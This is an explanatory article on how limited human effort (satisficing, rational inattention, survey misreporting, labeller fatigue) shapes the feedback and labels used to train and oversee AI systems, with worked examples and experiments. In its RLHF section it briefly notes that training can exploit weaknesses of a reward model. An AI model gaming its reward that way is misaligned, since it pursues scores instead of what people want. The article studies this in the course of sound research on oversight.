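# How limited effort affects the feedback people give AI systems

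## How AI systems learn from people, and why careful feedback is costly

Human feedback is any signal from a person that developers use to train or assess an AI system. It may be a rating, a comparison between two outputs, a correction, an edit, an acceptance or an intervention. Developers of chatbots, coding assistants, labelling tools and robots rely on it because a computer has no formula to check for much of what they want from a system, such as a fair summary or a considerate tone.

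Careful feedback takes time and mental effort. A reader can't properly judge a summary of a long document without reading the document. Many people do less and give an answer that is good enough for the purpose at hand. The training process records the answer but usually not the work behind it. The learned objective, meaning what a system comes to pursue after training on feedback, can then differ from what people want.

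Two older bodies of research help predict when people will put in less effort. Survey methodologists have studied for decades how respondents work through questionnaires. Economists have developed a theory of rational inattention, in which people choose how much to find out by weighing the value of information against the effort of attending to it.

### From a comparison to a trained system

The standard way of training a chatbot on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes it in stages. A developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Imitation has limits because good written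 answers are expensive, and qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct example to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the developer next asks them to compare answers that models have produced.

From these comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

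P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

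Developers then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from its earlier version. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, training may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving the answers. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and others replace human judgments with those of another AI system or with automatic checks of the answer.

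In PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. The recorded preference would be the same whether the person already knew the answer, looked it up, or simply liked the longer, more careful-sounding reply.

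### What each kind of feedback asks of a person

Comparisons are only one channel, and the effort falls in a different place in each.

| Feedback | What the person does | Where the effort lies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | Reading and checking both |
| Rating | Places one output on a scale | Checking it, and deciding what each point on the scale means |
| Correction | Indicates what the system should have done instead | Finding the fault and working out the right answer |
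| Edit | Rewrites part of the output | Finding the fault and composing a replacement |
| Acceptance | Approves or uses the output as it stands | Checking beforehand, if the person checks at all |
| Intervention | Stops or overrides the system while it acts | Watching all the time and reacting soon enough |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 taxonomy, draws attention to how much the person must produce: ratings concern behaviour that the system has already shown, whereas a demonstration requires someone to imagine a good course of action and then perform or describe it. A correction starts from something observed but still requires a better alternative. Acceptance requires no alternative, so in many tools agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing. One click approves a suggested label, while rejecting it means supplying another.

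*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes that one learning system can use such different signals by reading each as a choice from a set of possibilities. In a comparison the set is on the screen, while in a demonstration it is implicit and contains everything the person could have shown the system. A correction to a robot's movement is likewise evidence about what the person values, because the person could have left the movement alone. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions of good or bad features, and states the underlying assumption that people optimise over the choices open to them.

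A user who leaves a paragraph unchanged has chosen it over all possible rewrites only in a formal sense. If the user never thought of a rewrite, or never read the paragraph, the choice is poor evidence of the paragraph's quality.

### Satisficing

The American social scientist Herbert Simon questioned the same assumption in economics. The standard economic model assumed that people survey their options, calculate the consequences and pick the best option. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon considered people who deliberately simplify a situation until they can do the calculations it requires. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, he argued that information about alternatives takes effort to gather, and that nobody can know the consequences of many decisions anyway. People therefore "satisfice", meaning they settle for an acceptable option instead of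 working out the best one. Simon received the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for this work.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick carried the idea over to surveys. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) contains his proposal that some respondents, faced with a question that would take real effort to answer well, simply give a satisfactory answer. To see what they leave out, one needs an account of what a full answer involves. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, had described the answer to an attitude question as the product of four stages, and Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, built on that sequence:

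1. The respondent interprets the question and works out what it is after.
2. The respondent searches memory for relevant information.
3. The respondent combines what comes to mind into a judgment.
4. The respondent translates the judgment into one of the answers on offer.

People go through much the same steps when they give feedback on AI output. A rater scoring a medical answer for helpfulness from 1 to 7 must decide what "helpful" covers, recall or look up the relevant medical facts, weigh an accurate but curt reply against a friendly but vague one, and then choose between a 4 and a 5. The rater may have hundreds of such items to score in a working day.

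Krosnick distinguishes two degrees of saving effort, which lie on a continuum. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps but less thoroughly, reading hastily, searching memory briefly and judging carelessly. In strong satisficing, the respondent reads the question superficially, skips memory and judgment, and looks for an answer that will seem reasonable to the person asking. To find an easy answer, respondents may take the first reasonable option in a list, agree with whatever the question asserts, choose something "safe" such as the midpoint of a scale or the status quo, or pick at random. Each of these shortcuts has a counterpart in feedback to AI systems. For example, a person may approve a machine's suggestion because it is already there.

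Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability or motivation falls. Obscure wording, information that is hard to recall, a fast pace and distractions all make the task harder. Ability includes general skill at demanding mental work, practice in thinking about the topic, and having already formed a judgment about it. Motivation depends on how much the topic matters to the respondent, whether they believe their answers will have useful consequences, how the interviewer behaves, and fatigue. Someone who starts a questionnaire intending to answer well may tire of it after a few pages.

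The theory explains results from older survey experiments in which the order of the answer options changed people's choices in ways that had looked chaotic. When respondents read the options themselves, any order effect always favoured options near the top of the list. When interviewers read the options aloud, it nearly always favoured the last ones, which were still fresh in memory. Both effects tended to be stronger among people with more limited cognitive skills, as the theory would predict if those people were saving effort. The evidence on motivation fits the theory less well. Krosnick reports one study in which order effects were no stronger among respondents who found the topic unimportant or were unsure of their opinions, and another in which the effects did not grow later in the questionnaire.

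### Rational inattention

Satisficing theory describes the conditions under which effort falls, but it does not give a rate, such as how many more errors a reviewer will miss if checking takes twice as long. For a rate, one can turn to economics. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a decision-maker whose actions can depend on the world only through a communication channel of limited capacity, as measured in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Sims (2010), in *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics*, states the premise that people can process only a finite amount of information. Taking in facts can therefore require effort even when they are all freely available on the screen.

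Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible states of affairs have probabilities P_1, P_2 and so on, entropy is H = −Σ P_k log P_k. It is zero for someone who is certain and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. Learning lowers it, and the size of the drop is the amount of information gained. In the version that most later work uses, a person pays

attention cost = λ × (entropy before looking − expected entropy after looking),

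where λ is the price, in effort, of one unit of information. One way to picture this is a person who gets information by asking yes-or-no questions and pays for each. The person decides how many questions to ask and also which ones, and is free to learn a great deal about one aspect of a problem while ignoring another.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what such a person does when facing a list of options. The best strategy leaves some mistakes in place, because removing the last of them would cost more than it is worth. Seen from outside, the person chooses at random, with probabilities that follow a definite rule:

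P(i) = p_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j exp(v_j/λ).

Here P(i) is the probability of choosing option i in a particular case, v_i is the option's true value in that case, and p_i is how often the person chooses option i across all the cases that might come up. p_i results from the person's prior beliefs about the options and the effort that attention requires, rather than from a fixed habit. If λ is zero, the person always picks the best option. As λ grows without limit, the true values stop affecting the choice, and the person picks whichever option looked best before any checking.

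Suppose two options look alike beforehand, so that p is one half for each, but one is better by 1 unit. A person chooses the better option 88% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 62% of the time at λ = 2. The rule depends only on value divided by λ, so raising the stakes has the same effect as making attention easier. For example, doubling the difference in value at λ = 2 raises 62% to 73%. When the two p's are equal, the rule is again the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to value divided by λ. The scores in a fitted reward model therefore reflect how closely people looked as well as how good the outputs were.

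People who check AI output usually lean towards one answer before they start. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of a system's outputs overall, and rejecting a particular output is better by 1 unit. The reviewer rejects it 45% of the time at λ = 0.5, and only about 15% of the time at λ = 2. Even at λ = 0.5, the reviewer lets more than half of such bad outputs through, while the person who found it equally hard to pay attention picked the better of two options 88% of the time. The difference comes entirely from p, the reviewer's leaning towards acceptance.

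*Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), gives a hiring example with the same result. When studying applicants takes effort, an employer rarely turns down a brilliant one or hires a hopeless one, and makes most mistakes close to the borderline. If applicants are good on average, the employer treats each one as somewhat better than they are. If the average is high enough, the employer stops studying applicants and hires them based on expected quality alone.

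The direction of the effects behind these percentages is well supported, but the exact formula is less so. In one set of laboratory experiments that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, subjects saw a hundred red and blue balls on a screen and earned money for judging the mixture correctly. Their attention changed with the stakes as the theory predicts. But the entropy cost in the formula implies that telling 49 red balls from 51 should be no harder than telling 10 from 90, and people find it harder. The reviewers also expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions, where people have had time to learn what is worth looking at. It should therefore describe someone rating a thousand similar outputs better than someone facing a sudden, unfamiliar failure. Some inattention also doesn't come from weighing effort against reward. For example, investors log in to their accounts less after the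 market falls, when there is arguably more to find out.

### Why a reliable AI system gets less checking

Reviewers lean more towards accepting an AI system's output as its record improves. The theory's most important prediction about feedback is therefore that people check less when the system is usually right.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a correct verdict (accepting a good output or rejecting a bad one) is worth 1 unit, an incorrect verdict is worth nothing, and λ is 0.5. Suppose also that the reviewer knows how often the system errs. Matějka and McKay's equations then determine how often the reviewer accepts outputs overall, and therefore what share of errors the reviewer catches.

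| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs the reviewer rejects | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 30% | 70% | 12% |
| 20% | 47% | 12% |
| 15% | 24% | 12% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |

As the system improves, the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. The last column shows that cutting the system's error rate from 50% to 15% does not reduce the share of errors among accepted outputs, because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to save effort. Once errors drop below about 12%, checking is no longer worth the effort and the reviewer accepts everything, so acceptances contain no information about which outputs were good. At λ = 2, the reviewer stops checking much earlier, once fewer than about 38% of outputs are wrong. The two reviewers who each accepted 90% of outputs must therefore have expected different error rates. The one for whom attention takes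 less effort expected about a fifth of outputs to be wrong, and the other expected about two fifths.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's analysis of the time that AI saves, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. It treats checking as a search that takes κ minutes on average to find an error, if there is one. An error takes R minutes to repair if found and takes up c minutes later if missed. The best checking time is then κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the share of drafts with an error and q† = κ/(c − R) is the share below which checking is not worth the time. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%, and a worker should spend about twelve minutes checking each draft if a tenth of drafts are wrong, but less than one minute if a hundredth are. In this model too, errors get past the worker at a constant rate until the system is good enough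 to leave unchecked.

All of this assumes the reviewer knows how reliable the system is. People who overestimate it stop checking too early. Lijo calculates that a worker with these costs who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value will spend about 12 fewer minutes on each draft but lose about 33 minutes once missed errors are counted. This holds if the true rate is high enough that even this worker checks a little. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor does far less damage. Lijo tested this by having an AI model check drafts containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the AI checked seven fewer figures per draft and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Because the reviewer was a machine with its costs written into its instructions, the experiment tests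 the logic of Lijo's model but does not show how people behave.

The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) give some idea of that. Participants adjusted their oversight of AI agents to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, which are close to the factors either theory would include. Some knowingly reduced their oversight because they thought the task did not deserve more, while others realized only afterwards that they had done so. One participant started verifying things again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. People can also miss errors when they do check. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), participants missed small errors with large effects even though they had all the information, because it was in a long step-by-step record of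 the agent's work and λ was therefore high.

People can often check less without making the decision at hand worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) cites an earlier result by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt that, with two possible states, two possible actions and an entropy cost of attention, a machine's prediction never lowers the quality of a person's decisions on average, even though the person may look less. The newer paper finds that this does not hold in general. With more complicated decisions and other attention costs, advice can discourage so much private inquiry that decisions get worse, even though inquiring less is the right choice for the person once the saved effort is counted.

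Accepting an AI system's suggestions without checking them is a harder problem in training than in decision-making. A doctor who accepts a correct suggestion unchecked still makes a correct decision, but if a developer adds that acceptance to a training set, the system's own opinion is recorded as human feedback.

### A threshold or a slope

Both theories predict that people are less careful when care takes more effort, but they differ on how behavior changes. A satisficer has an acceptance threshold, the quality an output must reach to be accepted, and stops looking once an output meets it. A rationally inattentive person has no such stopping point, and the chance of a good choice rises smoothly as the stakes rise or attention takes less effort.

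Suppose someone sees two acceptable drafts one after the other, in random order, and one is better by 3 units. A satisficer takes the first draft, so they get the better one half the time. A rationally inattentive person to whom the drafts looked alike beforehand picks the better one more than 99% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 82% of the time at λ = 2. If the difference is only 1 unit, those figures fall to 88% and 62%, while the satisficer still gets the better draft half the time. A bonus for choosing well would raise the rationally inattentive person's figures, but it would change the satisficer's choice only if it raised the satisficer's threshold for an acceptable draft.

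The theories also differ in how they treat the order of options. A satisficer favors the first acceptable option simply because it comes first. In Matějka and McKay's rule, position matters only if it affects what people expect of an option or how much effort it takes to examine. The order effects in surveys therefore fit Krosnick's account more naturally.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Krosnick's respondents can save a little effort or a lot, and his three factors overlap with the economists' quantities. A hard task or an unpractised rater means a higher λ, and a rater who cares about the outcome has more at stake. Under rational inattention, effort can also change abruptly, because a rater stops checking once the system is reliable enough. A reviewer who approves everything could be a satisficer with a low threshold or someone who rationally saves effort because the system is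 reliable, and the approvals alone would not show which.

What an AI system learns from feedback depends on how people limit their effort. A satisficer approves any output that is good enough, so a system trained on those approvals is rewarded for meeting that standard but not for exceeding it. Rationally inattentive people, who weigh the effort of paying attention against its benefit, choose the better output more often as the gap in quality widens, so their choices still contain some information about how much better one output is than another. The more effort attention takes, the more choices a developer needs to detect a gap of the same size.

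## Survey respondents who answer no to avoid more questions

Krosnick's satisficers save effort on the question they are answering. Survey respondents can also save effort by giving an answer that prevents follow-up questions, which survey researchers call motivated misreporting. It is easier to measure than most careless answering because researchers can vary how easily respondents can tell which answers lead to more questions, and can sometimes compare the answers with official records.

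Respondents can avoid questions by answering no because surveys use filter questions to establish whether further questions apply. For example, respondents who answer yes to "Have you ever held a part-time job?" get follow-up questions about the dates, weekly hours and industry, while those who answer no skip them.

A respondent who clearly remembers buying a pair of shoes may still say no, because yes leads to more questions. The effort of answering those questions is different from the attention cost λ, which is the effort of finding out the right answer.

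### Two orders for the same questions

In the interleafed format, follow-up questions come immediately after each yes to a filter question, so respondents soon notice that a yes leads to more questions. In the grouped format, the interviewer asks all the filter questions before any follow-ups, so respondents have already answered the filters by the time they discover this.

Researchers assign people to the two formats at random, so the two groups should, on average, have held the same jobs and bought the same things. Any sizeable difference in their answers therefore comes from the format.

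Early experiments used questions about mental health and found fewer yeses to the later filters in the interleafed format, but respondents might have wanted to avoid a painful subject. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, therefore asked mainly about topics that were not sensitive. The format still generally made a difference. The gap grew as respondents went through more filters and was larger when the follow-ups were harder, as one would expect if respondents were learning how much work an honest yes brings.

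*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) gives the size of the gap in three surveys, one of which ran in two successive months.

| Survey | Filter questions | Follow-ups per yes | Yes answers, grouped | Yes answers, interleafed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web panel, April 2012 | 13 | 2 | 42.9% | 36.6% |
| Dutch web panel, May 2012 | 13 | 2 | 43.3% | 35.6% |
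| German telephone survey, 2011 | 18 | 4 | 42.4% | 37.9% |
| US face-to-face survey, 2013 | 16 | up to 6 | 49.5% | 46.2% |

The interleafed format reduced yeses by about one per respondent in the Dutch and German surveys, or roughly a sixth of all yeses in the Dutch panel and a tenth in the German survey. In the American survey, the gap was about half a yes per respondent and could be due to chance, since only 304 people took part. Bach and colleagues suggest that people may also answer more honestly when an interviewer is in the room.

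### Avoiding questions or agreeing too readily

The gap in the table could arise because people falsely answer no in the interleafed format to avoid follow-ups. It could also arise because the long run of filters in the grouped format encourages acquiescence, the tendency of some people to say yes to any yes-or-no question, and so produces false yeses. Only false noes would make the interleafed answers less accurate than the grouped ones.

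Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, found strong support for avoidance and less for acquiescence in the German telephone survey. They drew the sample from government employment records and linked people's answers to administrative data. They describe the result as the first clear evidence that grouping filter questions makes the answers more accurate. The evidence is strongest for the questions about jobs, because employment records can't confirm answers to other questions in the survey, such as whether someone bought trousers.

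In their earlier experiment, Kreuter and colleagues could also check some of the respondents' answers, but they found no evidence that grouping the filter questions reduced errors in the answers to them. Grouping also left more of the follow-up questions unanswered.

A set of 59 interviews at the US Census Bureau suggests that some of the extra yeses in the grouped format are mistakes, so the gap between the formats may overstate how much people avoid follow-up questions. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions* (Fobia, Kephart and Nelson, 2017) reports that ten of the fifteen people who tried both formats found details easier to remember in the interleafed one. In the grouped sections, some people could not recall having said yes to an item even after a reminder. One woman changed many of her yeses to no when she reached the follow-ups, because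 she had reported the same purchases twice.

Grouping the initial questions before the follow-ups hides the fact that a yes leads to more questions, but it makes each follow-up harder to answer. Eckman and Kreuter (2015), in *Misreporting to looping questions in surveys*, distinguish two parts of respondent burden, the length of the whole interview and the effort each question takes. They compared two ways of asking about past employers and homes. An interviewer can ask for the total number first, which conceals the follow-ups but doesn't help respondents remember, or go through the employers one at a time, which helps memory but shows that each additional employer means more questions. Neither way did better on both the number of employers and the details about them.

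### When the effect fails to appear

Eckman and colleagues also found that underreporting does not always occur. Fobia and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which a US household spending survey showed no significant difference between the formats.

Predicting who will misreport has proved difficult. Bach and colleagues estimated how likely each respondent had been to take part in the survey. The gap between the formats was not significantly larger in the least likely quarter than in the most likely quarter in any of the four datasets, even though reluctant people should be the keenest to shorten a survey. Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, found that misreporting did not get worse from one month to the next, even though people who return to a survey know where the follow-up questions are.

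Small screens, slow loading and distractions make a survey more tedious on a phone, which should make avoiding questions more attractive. Daikeler, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated misreporting in smartphone surveys*, randomly assigned 3,517 members of a German online panel to answer on a phone or a computer. Both groups said yes less often in the interleafed format, and the device made no difference to how often they did so. The extra burden instead led phone users to give poorer answers to the follow-up questions, especially in the grouped format.

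Respondent burden and low motivation thus poorly predict how much a particular person will misreport, even though both are part of Krosnick's account of satisficing. The experiments better support the narrower claim that, on average, people say yes less often once they can see that a yes leads to more questions.

The effect can be large. *Asking follow-up probes for selected responses in survey scales can affect responses* describes an online experiment with a twelve-item questionnaire on psychological health. A random half of the participants got a follow-up question after every answer that suggested distress. They gave fewer such answers than the other half, and the difference grew over the course of the questionnaire. By the last few items, participants who got no follow-ups were about twice as likely to report distress. They also earned about twice as much per hour because they finished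 sooner. Reluctance to write about one's distress may explain part of the difference in reported distress, as in the early mental health experiments. Either way, a researcher who asked these follow-up questions would find less distress than one who did not.

### Tired respondents and the order of questions

People can also leave things out because they are tired, whether or not they have noticed that answering no avoids more questions. To measure this, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues randomized the order of questions in household surveys in rural Liberia and Malawi (*Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, 2022). The interviews lasted about two and a half hours. After the same opening sections, each respondent answered three blocks of questions in one of six orders, so some people got a given question earlier than others.

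An extra hour of interview time raised the chance of a skipped item by 10 to 64%, depending on the topic and the form of the question. The effect was largest for open questions, such as how many gifts of money the respondent had made. In the open-question categories with a clear effect, respondents listed 26 to 64% fewer items per extra hour. The effect was smaller when interviewers read out a fixed list, such as some 35 foods, and asked about each item, which left respondents with less to remember. The clear effects for these lists ranged from 10 to 19%, and five of the nine lists, including those on savings and loans, showed no clear effect.

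Skipped items count as zero in a total, so reported food spending fell by 25% for each extra hour of survey time before the spending questions. This figure is an extrapolation, because changing the question order moved the spending questions by only about 24 minutes on average. At that rate, a 24-minute delay would lower reported spending by about 10%.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on how general the problem is. Jeong and colleagues cite one in Ethiopia, where asking about diet 15 minutes later in a phone interview reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8 to 17%. They also cite one among Kenyan farmers that found no effect of survey time.

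Jeong and colleagues also tried to separate tiredness from learned avoidance. Some of their respondents had already answered many rounds of a shorter phone survey when the researchers began to vary its order, so they knew that a yes would lead to more questions. If they were using that knowledge, they could have said no from the first question, and a question's position should hardly have mattered. But position mattered about as much as in the long interviews, which suggests that mental effort was wearing people down. People also underreported things that are hard to forget, such as owning livestock, so forgetfulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tiredness may also make people readier to use a shortcut they already knew.

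### Errors that point one way

In many household surveys, one person answers for the whole family. Ambler and colleagues (2021), in *Are we done yet?*, randomized the order in which respondents in rural Ghana reported on each household member's work. Moving a person back by one position reduced their reported activities by 2.2%. Overall, the survey missed about one in twelve activities (7.9%), and closer to one in nine for women and young people. These groups tended to come later in the list, and a late position also reduced their reported activities more than it did other people's.

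Tiredness and avoidance both lead respondents to leave out work they did, which lowers the totals. These errors do not cancel out, as they would if some respondents overstated their work by as much as others understated it. They also distort comparisons. A reader of the Ghanaian data would underestimate both the amount of work done and women's share of it.

A larger sample reduces random sampling error but does not correct for false "no" answers. Suppose 42% of people have bought shoes recently but only 38% say so. In a random sample of 100 people, the usual 95% margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points either way, so a result of 38% is compatible with the true figure. With 10,000 people, the margin shrinks to about one point, and the resulting range of 37% to 39% excludes the true figure.

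Randomizing the order of questions spreads the missing reports more evenly, so that the same person or topic does not always come last, but it does not recover them. To do that, researchers have to shorten the interview, help people remember or reduce the extra work that follows a yes.

### From survey answers to training labels

AI developers often collect training data through tasks that resemble web surveys. A labeller sees an image, a post or a pair of chatbot answers, reads a question about it and picks from a list of replies. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that developers should therefore use what survey methodologists have learned about collecting accurate answers. They extend the argument to the human feedback used in reinforcement learning, where developers often ask labellers for opinions.

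Some of the same problems occur in data labelling. In one experiment, labellers judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, with both questions either on one screen or on separate screens. Those who saw separate screens applied both labels more often, and models trained on their labels performed better. Survey respondents likewise consider options more fully when they answer yes or no to each than when they tick all that apply. Another study found that labellers flagged tweets less often later in the task, as tired survey respondents might, but the study's design could not show why.

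Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend that developers borrow from survey practice by randomizing the order of items, recording how long labellers spend on each screen, inserting items with known answers and asking people who click through quickly to slow down. In surveys, such requests have slowed respondents without causing them to quit.

Labelling also differs from answering a survey in ways that may change how people save effort. A survey covers many topics and ends when the questions run out, whereas a labeller judges similar items one after another and can often stop at any time. Hsieh, Eckman and colleagues, in *Data Quality Concerns in Scientific Tasks*, tested the two filter formats on a labelling task with 40 photographs of buildings in Haiti. Participants reported whether they could see a beam, column, slab or wall, and whether it was damaged. The effect was the opposite of the one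 found in surveys, with participants reporting an average of about 87 visible elements in the interleafed format and 69 in the grouped one. These results are preliminary, and only about four in ten participants completed the task, so the people who remained in the two formats may have differed. Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues, in *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, did not find the usual effect in an ordinary survey from the same project either, as the difference between formats was not statistically significant. The labelling experiment is therefore weak evidence that labellers are immune to the problem, but it shows that survey results cannot be assumed to apply to labelling. Correcting a machine's suggestion is a closer match to the filter question, because disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

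Surveys also have a different purpose from labels. They estimate a figure for a population, such as the share of adults with a part-time job. A system learns a rule from labels and applies it to new cases, so it matters which cases the labellers miss as well as how many.

Suppose 90% of long posts and 60% of short posts are hateful, and labellers never flag a harmless post but miss some hateful ones. If they miss 30% of hateful posts regardless of length, a model trained on their labels will learn probabilities of 63% for long posts and 42% for short ones. Both are too low, but the model still ranks long posts as more likely to be hateful, and a developer who knows about the shortfall can correct for it by lowering the cutoff score for removing posts. If labellers instead miss half of the hateful long posts and none of the hateful short ones, the model will learn 45% for long posts and 60%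 for short ones. It will then rank the posts in the wrong order, which changing the cutoff can't fix.

Random ordering can therefore help labels more than it helps a survey total. Labellers still miss as many posts, but they aren't always tired when they reach the same kind of post, which helps preserve the ranking. Random ordering helps less if tired labellers are especially likely to skip long or difficult posts.

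## Annotators asked to correct an AI system's suggestions

Developers often have a machine label data first and then pay people to confirm or correct its suggested labels, called pre-annotations. Reviewers may undercorrect by accepting a wrong suggestion or overcorrect by rejecting a right one. Since rejecting a suggestion often takes more work than accepting it, reviewers have a reason to accept, much as survey respondents have a reason to answer no to a filter question.

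### An experiment with emissions tables

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested whether that extra work changes what reviewers do. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks, and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a suggested value, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions other than those from the electricity it buys, such as emissions from business travel.

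The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. This let them control which suggestions were wrong. They could score every answer because experts had already worked out the correct values.

The researchers varied three features of the task independently and assigned people at random to the eight combinations. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 everyone earned, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

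Everyone then saw the same seven remaining tables in random order, with four wrong suggestions and three right ones. Beck and colleagues counted only these seven in their results. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected them all would have scored 57%.

### Fewer corrections without a loss of accuracy

Participants who had to type in a value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. If the requirement had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, but these participants still made fewer corrections and rejected fewer right suggestions.

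With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, each percentage point increase in undercorrection lowers accuracy by four sevenths of a point, and each point decrease in overcorrection raises it by three sevenths. So for accuracy to hold steady, overcorrection must have fallen by a third more than undercorrection rose. Having to type a value may discourage doubtful rejections as well as justified ones. It also makes people look for the right value, and they may then find that the suggestion was right. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

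The abstract gives a more negative impression. Beck and colleagues report there that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people accept more wrong suggestions, but they leave out the fall in overcorrection and the result for accuracy. The rewritten abstract in the *Harvard Data Science Review* (Beck and colleagues, 2026) adds that the early suggestions had no meaningful effect, but still leaves out those two results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, cites the experiment as an example of people relying too much on automation and mentions only the missed corrections. A reader of any of these would probably conclude that the requirement made the labels worse.

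Emphasizing undercorrection makes more sense if the labels will train another model. Reviewers who accept a wrong suggestion all give the same wrong label, while those who reject a correct one may each type something different.

### Lack of effort or lack of ability

Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the researchers had altered the digits and about 77% of those in which the value came from the wrong year or scope in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be caught only by understanding the rules for a valid figure. On a table from BlackBerry's report, only 21% answered correctly. The suggestion was right, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for Scope 2 emissions. Participants who doubted the figure but accepted it to avoid typing a replacement would have answered correctly.

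Limited effort could produce this pattern. An annotator who only checks that the suggested number is in the right row and column will catch altered digits and misplaced values, but will miss a number that breaks the rules. The rules were on every screen, but applying them took more work than matching numbers. Limited ability could produce the same pattern, because an annotator who doesn't understand the rules won't catch these errors by trying harder.

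Beck and colleagues lean towards ability as the explanation. The bonus did not improve accuracy, some participants wrote to say that they enjoyed the work, and accuracy varied too much between tables for people to have been clicking the same answer throughout. But the bonus's lack of effect is weak evidence. Since only a tenth of participants could win it, it was worth 7.5 pence on average, or about 4% of the basic payment. Under either theory of limited effort, people would respond little to such a small reward, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too low or seemed out of reach.

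The timing data are also inconclusive. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. They spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Participants' total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, but in the regression, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. A participant who spent a long time on a table may have been checking carefully or may have been confused.

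### Trust in the machine

About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with less favourable views corrected more suggestions. They therefore rejected more correct suggestions, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for demographics and time spent. But the attitudes were not randomly assigned, and suspicion helps on a test where most of the suggestions are wrong. If 95% of suggestions were right, the extra overcorrections might outweigh the extra errors caught.

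The first three suggestions made no clear difference to participants' later answers. In the theory of rational inattention, people who expect more errors have more reason to check, so one would expect three wrong suggestions in a row to make participants more suspicious. Participants may already have had firm expectations, may have judged each table separately, or may not have noticed the early errors.

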